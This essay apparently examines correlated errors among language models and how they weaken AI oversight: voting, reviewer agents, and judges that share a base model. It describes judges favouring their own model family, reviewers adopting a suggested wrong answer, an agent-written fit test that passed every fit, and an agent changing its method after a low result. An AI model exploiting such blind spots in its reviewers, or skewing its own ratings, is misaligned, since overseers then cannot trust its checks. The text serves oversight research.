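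For the most critical systems, it may be impossible to test whether failures are independent. Aviation regulators want some aircraft systems to fail less than once in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at this level. Joint failures could be far more common than they would be under independence and still never occur during testing.

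### Language models with the same wrong answers

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how interest in N-version programming has revived because language models, AI models trained on large amounts of text, can write many versions of a program cheaply. The models' errors may be correlated too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this correlation using answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models on standard sets of questions. The study also asked 20 models to rate how well job applicants' résumés matched job descriptions.

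| Data | Models | Task | Agreement expected by chance when both are wrong | Average measured agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 questions, most with ten options | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 questions with four options | 33.3% | 60% |
| Résumés | 20 | 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions | | |

For the multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Accurate models agree on many correct answers, so counting every question would make them look similar even if their mistakes were unrelated. If a question has $k$ options and the models choose at random among the wrong ones, they will agree with probability $1/(k-1)$. This is one third for the Helm questions. The Hugging Face questions have between three and ten options, and the average probability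 is 12.7 percent. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5 percent of the pairs on Helm.

Because the résumé ratings have no objectively correct values, Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. For models from different companies, the correlation between these errors was typically about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings. If a person rates an applicant too low, both models will appear to have rated the applicant too high.

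Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which model characteristics were associated with more agreement. On Hugging Face, agreement on wrong answers was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Two Helm models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on about 60 percent of their joint errors. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression gives about 74 percent.

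### Text-unicorn and Palmyra

On Helm, Google's text-unicorn@001 and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions, or roughly 3,100. They chose the same wrong option on all but about four of these (99.87 percent), although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two models.

For comparison, two of Meta's models, one of which extends the other to process images, agreed on 97 percent of their joint errors. Text-unicorn and Palmyra agreed on an even larger share of theirs. Their agreement can't be coincidence, and hard questions wouldn't explain it either, because other pairs answered the same questions and agreed much less. The two services most likely used the same underlying model or closely related versions of one. Training one model on the other's answers would probably have left more differences. A mix-up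 in the leaderboard's records could also have produced the match, and the answers alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

Although these models came from different companies, they would count as almost exactly one independent source, not two, in the formula for the effective number of results.

### Correcting for accuracy

Another way to avoid mistaking accuracy for similarity is to include all the answers and subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this kind called CAPA:

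$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies. If the models are correct with probabilities $a_1$ and $a_2$, and every question has $k$ options, then

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1}$$

The first term covers agreement on correct answers, and the second covers agreement on wrong ones. A $\kappa_p$ of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and values near 1 mean they almost always agree.

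Suppose that two pairs of models answer four-option questions, and that the models in each pair agree on 72 percent of them:

| | Less accurate pair | More accurate pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 50% | 80% |
| Observed agreement | 72% | 72% |
| Expected agreement | 33.3% | 65.3% |
| $\kappa_p$ | 0.58 | 0.19 |

The same agreement is strong evidence of similarity in the less accurate pair but only modest evidence in the more accurate one.

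CAPA can also use the probabilities that models assign to the options. In an example by Goel and colleagues, two models choose the same option on each of two questions, and both are right on only one of them. One model assigns probabilities of 90 and 80 percent to its choices, and the other assigns 70 and 60 percent. An older measure, based only on whether each answer is right or wrong, gives the maximum similarity of 1. CAPA, calculated from the probabilities, gives 0.21.

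Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity was higher among the more accurate models, so the pattern that Kim and colleagues found also appears with a different measure. But the two analyses aren't fully independent, because both used Hugging Face data and many of the same kinds of question.

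### Tests on newer models

More recent models also share errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. They improved the chance baseline by accounting for some wrong options being chosen more often than others. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would match by chance. The excess agreement still averaged about 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

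They also tested whether models that write similar text make similar mistakes. If a compression program shrinks a text to length $C(x)$, the distance between texts $x$ and $y$ is

$$\text{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x),\,C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),\,C(y)\}}$$

where $xy$ is the two texts joined together. If they share many patterns, the joined text compresses to little more than the length of one of them, and the distance is small. Tieman and Markou applied this to the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and corrected for how often each character occurred. Excess agreement on the separate test questions fell from 0.167 for the most similar group of pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in meaning did not show this pattern.

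*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured correlation coefficients directly, in a test where models chose the better of two answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. For all six leading models the correlation was 0.44, making them equivalent to about 1.9 independent models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, was only 0.07.

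*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 with methods that give less weight to extreme values. Averaging the 15 models would have reduced their bias by a factor of 3.9 if their errors had been independent, but on one set of questions it didn't reduce the bias at all.

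*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. This figure needs more caution, because forecasters' errors can be correlated even when no forecaster has made a mistake. If two forecasters both give unpredictable events a 50 percent chance, both forecasts will be too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't, so their errors will be perfectly correlated. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if those forecasters faced equally unpredictable questions.

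### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Models can make the same errors because of the questions rather than anything the models have in common. Kim and colleagues looked only at cases where both models were wrong, which removes the effect of questions that are simply hard, but not of tempting wrong options. If 70 percent of independent mistakes on a four-option question fall on one option and 15 percent on each of the other two, two models that are both wrong will agree 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent if mistakes were spread evenly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth and that more accurate models may choose them more often. This could partly explain why more accurate models agree more when they are wrong.

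Tieman and Markou's baseline corrects for tempting options but not fully for difficulty. It uses each model's overall error rate, so a question that most models get wrong still adds to the excess over the baseline. Goel and colleagues checked difficulty separately and found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

Errors in an answer key can substantially raise the measured correlation between two models' errors, because both models lose marks for correct answers to the same questions. Suppose the key is wrong for 5 percent of four-option questions and the models make mistakes independently. If each model is really wrong 30 percent of the time, their marked errors will have a correlation of about 0.08. If each is really wrong only 5 percent of the time, the correlation will be about 0.47. More accurate models would therefore appear to share more errors even if they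 had no weakness in common.

Researchers can test this by checking the answer key. For the numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5 percent of the key's answers as possibly wrong. Removing them changed the models' average error per question by 5.3 percent, so errors in the key were not the main cause there. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models tested failed on the same 6 of 46 graduate-level science questions. Those questions could be flawed, or the models could share a misconception, and the sample is too small to tell which.

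### Training data, design and distillation

All models on a leaderboard face the same questions and answer key, so these can't easily explain why some pairs share more errors than others of similar accuracy. The extra agreement within companies and architectures suggests that the models themselves have something in common, as does the link between similar writing and similar mistakes. However, the small models from the same family in the estimation test were not noticeably more correlated than other pairs, so the effect of a common origin may depend on the task.

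Identifying what the models have in common is much harder. Many models on Hugging Face are modified versions of a few published ones, so two models with the same architecture may also share training data and even most of their parameters. The regression can't separate these influences. Goel and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that switching to Mamba, an architecture quite different from the usual one, may not be enough to make models' errors more diverse. This is weak evidence that the common factor is training data.

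Distillation, or training one model on another's output, can also pass on errors. Goel and colleagues left out pairs from the same developer, which excluded distillation within a company but could not exclude it between companies. The cases of text-unicorn and Palmyra show that public information about how models are related can be incomplete.

Knight and Leveson could narrow down the causes more easily. They had told their programmers to work separately, and all the common faults in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so copying is an unlikely cause. The remaining candidates are the difficulty of the problem and what the programmers had learned beforehand. To separate the causes in language models, researchers would need to train models themselves, first varying the data while keeping the design fixed, then varying the design while keeping the data fixed,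 with no model learning from another's output. This would be expensive for large models, but small ones could provide a first test.

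## AI checkers built on the same models and tools

Researchers have begun to use AI agents, language models that can run code and other software, to check the work of other agents. Typically, one agent produces an analysis, several others repeat or review it, and a vote or a judging model determines whether it is accepted. If the agents share a model or tools, they may all miss the same error, as rival experiments may when they share a calibration.

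Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, built such a pipeline for particle physics. A physicist writes a short request, for example to measure the mass and width of the Z boson with archived ALEPH data. An executor agent plans the analysis, writes the code and estimates the uncertainties. At each stage up to six kinds of reviewing agent look for mistakes, and at the main stages an arbiter agent reads their reports and decides whether the executor must revise its work. A physicist has to approve the analysis before the agents can use the full data. The agents may share almost everything else:

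| Shared component | In the physics pipeline | Error it could pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Claude Opus 4.8 for executor, reviewers and arbiter | A misconception from training |
| Prompts | Common instructions on methods and conventions | A missing source of uncertainty |
| Retrieved sources | A library of LEP papers, for the ALEPH analyses | A wrong published value |
| Code libraries | A prescribed set of Python packages | A bug or an unsuitable default |
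| Test data | The same simulated events | A fault in the simulation |
| Scoring program | Tests of how well a fit describes the data | A test that passes bad fits |

Moreno and colleagues gave one reviewer only the physicist's request and the finished work, not the instructions or checklists. An omission in the instructions can't mislead this reviewer directly, but the reviewer still runs on the same base model as the executor.

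### Repeating an analysis

In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI*, Kleidermacher, Windt and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's work varies when it starts again from scratch. Their agent analysed light from colour centres, which are defects in crystals such as diamond and may be useful in quantum devices. It wrote a research plan and then a code library before carrying out the analysis.

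They first had the agent write 30 separate plans from the same description of an experiment. To compare two plans, they used the F1 score, which is twice the number of shared items divided by the total number of items in both. With the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lists of physical models to test averaged 0.64 for a diamond experiment and 0.84 for one with silicon carbide. The lists of papers the agent consulted scored lower, at 0.38 and 0.30.

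They then ran the analysis 35 times from a single plan. In the silicon carbide experiment, the middle half of the results spanned less than 0.06 percent of the median for every parameter. For the strength of the coupling between a colour centre and the light around it, which was about 171 MHz, that is a span of no more than about 0.1 MHz. But among the physical models that included both of the colour centre's optical transitions, the coupling averaged 173 MHz with a spread of 5 MHz. The scatter between runs therefore greatly understates the uncertainty, because it leaves out most of the effect of choosing a different model. Kleidermacher and colleagues suggest that the common code library may be one reason the runs agreed so closely.

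Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, gave similar results. Its plans were usually longer but rarely contained an effect or strategy missing from Sonnet's.

Analyses can differ more when the agents have more freedom. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), changing the language model or the persona in the prompt shifted the results systematically, even among analyses that an AI judge had approved. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports that review by other agents did not remove such differences. When results did converge, the agents seemed to be imitating examples they had seen rather than responding to evaluations of their own work. Agreement reached only after agents see each other's work is therefore weaker evidence than agreement beforehand, just as agreement among speed-of-light measurements is less convincing if physicists were aiming for the accepted value.

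Repeated reports can also come from one source. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) describes a test in which a language model extracted information from artificial documents and its reports were combined as if they were independent. With one report, the calculated range contained the true value 94 percent of the time. With 32 reports on the same evidence, the range was much narrower and contained the true value only 26 percent of the time. The errors in repeated reports had a correlation of about 0.72, so by the formula for the effective number of results, 32 reports are equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones.

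Removing reports that look alike doesn't solve this problem. When Bara changed only the wording and presentation, the number of groups found by a program for grouping similar reports changed by 1.4 on average. When he changed the number of real sources by a factor of four, it changed by only 0.04. The text of the reports may not show which sources each agent used, so a pipeline has to record them.

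### Voting and debate

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested majority voting among 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, the models answered about 75 percent correctly. If 15 models of this accuracy made independent errors, a majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. The actual vote scored 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

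When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Two models choosing wrong options at random would agree a third of the time, though the chance level is higher if the 87 percent counts how many models chose the most popular wrong option. Some of these errors came from the test itself. A few of the hardest questions referred to a document the models had not received or a ruling made after their training, and one had contradictory numbers in an answer option.

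Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. That is true for someone who already knows which model is best, but the vote beat the average model by almost 10 percentage points, and only four of the 15 models beat the vote. The researchers also infer that the models collectively contain the answers, because at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. This inference is unsafe, because if 15 people guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7 percent of four-option questions.

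Running one model repeatedly helps even less than combining different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that 30 numerical estimates from a single model were equivalent to 1.10 independent estimates, and 30 from different models were equivalent to 1.65. Averaging 30 estimates from one model typically reduced the error by 1.7 percent. If each model had been equally likely to estimate too high or too low on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent.

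In the same study, models saw each other's answers and revised their own. Three rounds of this reduced the spread within a team by 93 percent but hardly changed the error common to its members, so the final spread is a poor guide to the error. Models that revised their answers without seeing any others improved at least as much. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 percent compared with using each model separately, but none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than the best team made from one model.

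### How a reviewer responds to familiar errors

A reviewing agent usually sees the executor's answer before it works out its own. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how a suggested answer affects a model that already favours some answers over others. In their theory, the odds of the suggested answer $v$ against another answer $y$ become

$$\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = e^{\phi}\left(\frac{q(v)}{q(y)}\right)^w$$

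where $q$ is the probability the model gave an answer beforehand, $p$ is the probability afterwards, $\phi$ is the strength of the suggestion and $w$ is the weight of the earlier odds. In arithmetic tests, $w$ was between 0.20 and 0.65.

One of the paper's examples is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127 but which a model might easily calculate as 137. Suppose a model initially gives 127 a probability of 60 percent, 137 30 percent and 152 0.3 percent. If $w$ is 0.4 and $e^{\phi}$ is 3, suggesting 137 makes it 2.3 times as likely as 127, so the model will probably adopt it. Suggesting 152 makes that answer only 0.36 times as likely as 127.

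Giving more credence to a plausible suggestion is reasonable in itself. Under Bayes's rule $w$ would be 1, which would make the difference between 137 and 152 even larger. But a rational reviewer would also consider which mistakes the source tends to make, and give little weight to 137 from a source that often gets 137 by mistake. This is especially important if the reviewer and the executor use the same base model, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

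Kawada and Kellis tested 12 models on arithmetic, logic and scientific problems. As the theory predicts, errors typical of the receiving model lowered its performance more than random errors at the same rate. Asking the model to check an answer did not always prevent this. In one set of logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer in a separate check still adopted it 93 to 100 percent of the time when they had to give a final answer. A safer design would get the verdict separately and have ordinary software block any answer that fails.

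### Judges from the same model family

Judging models also tend to rate text from their own family more highly. Researchers measuring this have to separate a judge's bias from the quality of the text. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) compared four older families of open-weight models. For each family, they took the average support its answers received from its own judge and subtracted the average from the other three judges. Qwen's answers, for example, averaged 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the others, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The difference was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma.

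With answer quality taken into account, Qwen and Yi both have a bias of 7.6 points. A simpler method, comparing how one judge scores different families, would have misleadingly given a bias of 16 points for Qwen and almost none for Yi, mainly because Qwen's answers were better.

No model in this test judged its own answers, so the bias toward a judge's own model family doesn't require the judge to recognise its own work. Familiar wording may explain part of the bias. The judges assigned about twice the probability per token (a word or part of a word) to text from their own family, and including this in the analysis reduced the estimated family effect by 61 percent. Presentation order was a bigger problem, as swapping two answers changed the winner in 55 percent of comparisons.

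The bias also appears in newer models. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly more lenient towards answers from their own model families. In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the models' names removed only about 8 percent of the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found signs of the same preference in models that process images.

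This kind of bias could affect a measurement that Anthropic published in September 2026. In a post on the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings behind this estimate.

A constant bias can't explain most of that rise. If the raters wrongly credited Claude with leading a fixed share of the work that people lead, that share can't have been much above 1 percent, or the February figure would have been higher. The more serious possibility is that the bias has grown. There may now be many more projects in which Claude does most of the work but a person makes the important decisions, and a generous rater could count these as led by Claude. To test this, researchers could have people and models from other companies rate a random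 sample of projects without seeing the original ratings.

### What the reviewers found in physics analyses

Review by the same model can still catch mistakes. In Moreno and colleagues' pipeline, a draft included the claim that ALEPH data strongly excluded certain simulations. The reviewers traced the claim to an oversimplified treatment of correlated uncertainties, and the executor removed it.

Another error was in a program the agents had written themselves to check how well a fit described the data. It made every fit look nearly perfect, with a probability of about 0.99. After the executor replaced it with a standard test, the main fit passed only narrowly, with a probability of 0.065. Until then, any number of reviewers could have relied on the program's output and agreed that the fit was good.

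That fit came from an analysis of Higgs bosons in public CMS data. Its first result for the signal strength, which the Standard Model predicts to be 1, was 0.34 ± 1.20. The agent then replaced an assumed background from top quarks with a measurement from the data and obtained 1.20 ± 1.13. The new background estimate is better, but the agent started using it in the fit only after the first result came out low, which leaves room for expectation bias.

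Moreno and colleagues compared nine values with published ones, and eight agreed within two standard deviations. The ninth, the width of the Z boson, was 3.4 standard deviations too low because the agent had not fully corrected the selection efficiency. Comparing with published values helps find mistakes like this one, but not errors in the published values themselves. For example, ALEPH's published hadronic cross-section includes the luminosity error from the pull of the bunches. An agent that matched it exactly would have reproduced an error of about 0.1 percent.

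Moreno and colleagues also ran the Higgs analysis once each with GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. All three results were compatible with the Standard Model, although the Fable result was negative. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the uncertainties are about as large as the expected signal. The runs also used the same data, so they should share much of their statistical error, and the differences between their results come mostly from the agents' choices.

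Other tests of agents in particle physics have had mixed results. *Collider-Bench* (2026) gave six agents ten tasks from four LHC analyses, and none reliably matched a physicist working with an agent. In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a supervised agent reproduced a published simulation study to within about 2 percent. The comparison checks the agent's work, but an error in the simulation's physics could affect both results. Physicists supervised the LEP measurement in *Agentic AI -- Physicist Collaboration in Experimental Particle Physics* (2026) more closely, making the scientific decisions and reviewing the output at each step.

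Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* that physicists often have no easy, independent way to check an agent's code. They propose a public registry of tested, versioned tools that agents can use instead of writing everything themselves. This should prevent many mistakes, but an error in a popular tool would affect more analyses. Version numbers would at least help physicists find and repeat those analyses, which is difficult when each agent has written its own code.

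### Formal proofs

In mathematics, proofs can be checked without relying on a language model's judgement. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with formal proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

To use Lean, someone first writes the theorem and its definitions in a formal language, then supplies a proof in which every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. A small program called the kernel checks each step by fixed rules. The kernel can have bugs, but its checks do not depend on whether an argument is familiar or well written. Its errors should therefore have little in common with those of the language model that wrote the proof.

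However, Lean can't check whether the formal theorem is the intended one. Suppose a model tries to prove the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. If it writes "differ by at most 2" and omits the requirement that the primes be different, every prime forms a pair with itself. The statement then follows from the ancient proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept a proof of this statement, but the twin prime conjecture would still be open.

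If one model writes the manuscript, the formal theorem and the proof, a misunderstanding of the problem could appear in all three. A mathematician can look for this by reading only the formal theorem and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. Two people can also formalise the problem separately and use Lean to test whether their versions are equivalent.

Scientific code has the same problem, since a program can run without errors but calculate the wrong quantity. Hammad and Nojiri (2026), in *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, use several agents to trace how a program calculates its main results, compare this with the intended analysis, and look for ambiguities in the original request. This could expose many hidden assumptions, but unlike Lean's kernel, the agents making the comparison may misunderstand the request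 in the same way as the agent that wrote the code.

### Remedies from physics

Physicists' main ways of finding shared errors have counterparts for AI agents:

| In physics | With AI agents | Errors it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A different simulation, such as Herwig instead of Pythia | A model from another family | Misconceptions common to both families |
| A different method, such as changing the beam energy instead of using radiative return | A separate calculation or a formal proof | A wrong input or problem statement |
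| Measuring instead of simulating, as BABAR did with extra photons | An experiment or new data | Errors in the measurement |
| Adding a known signal to test an analysis | Planting known errors for reviewers to find | Errors unlike the planted ones |

Using a checker from **another model family** is the easiest remedy to adopt. It should reduce family bias in judging, but it won't make the models' errors independent, because measurements show that errors are correlated even between models from different companies. Manrique and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, their comparison included correct answers, on which accurate models agree even if their errors are unrelated.

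The measured correlations also come mostly from questions with known answers, and may not hold for open research questions. Models that make different mistakes on a law exam might still make the same mistakes in a physics analysis.

Checking a result by a different method usually gives stronger evidence, provided that the method avoids the suspect step. An agent that checks an integral by rereading the derivation may repeat the original misunderstanding, whereas a numerical calculation can expose it.

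**Measuring instead of simulating** works best when an experiment can answer the question. A new experiment can test an agent's prediction, no matter how many models agreed with it. But experiments are often slow and expensive, and they can't test every judgement. For example, no instrument can measure whether a person or an AI model led a research project, because that depends on how people define leadership.

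Physicists can plant errors in a set of analyses to measure how often reviewers miss the same ones. Suppose they plant 100 errors, and each of two reviewing agents misses 10. If the agents miss errors independently, they should both miss about one. If they both miss seven, the correlation between their misses is 0.67, and adding the second reviewer reduces the number of undetected errors only from 10 to 7.

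The planted errors should come from real mistakes found by people or experiments. If the reviewers' own base model invents them, it will probably leave out the kinds of mistake it doesn't recognise. Physicists face a similar limitation, but they can often describe a fault in a detector or calibration with a few numbers and calculate its effect on a result. Nobody can yet do this for a misconception in a language model, so a good score on planted errors is weak evidence that the reviewers would catch very different ones. Researchers also need to repeat the test whenever the base model changes, because an update can change the executor and all its reviewers at once.
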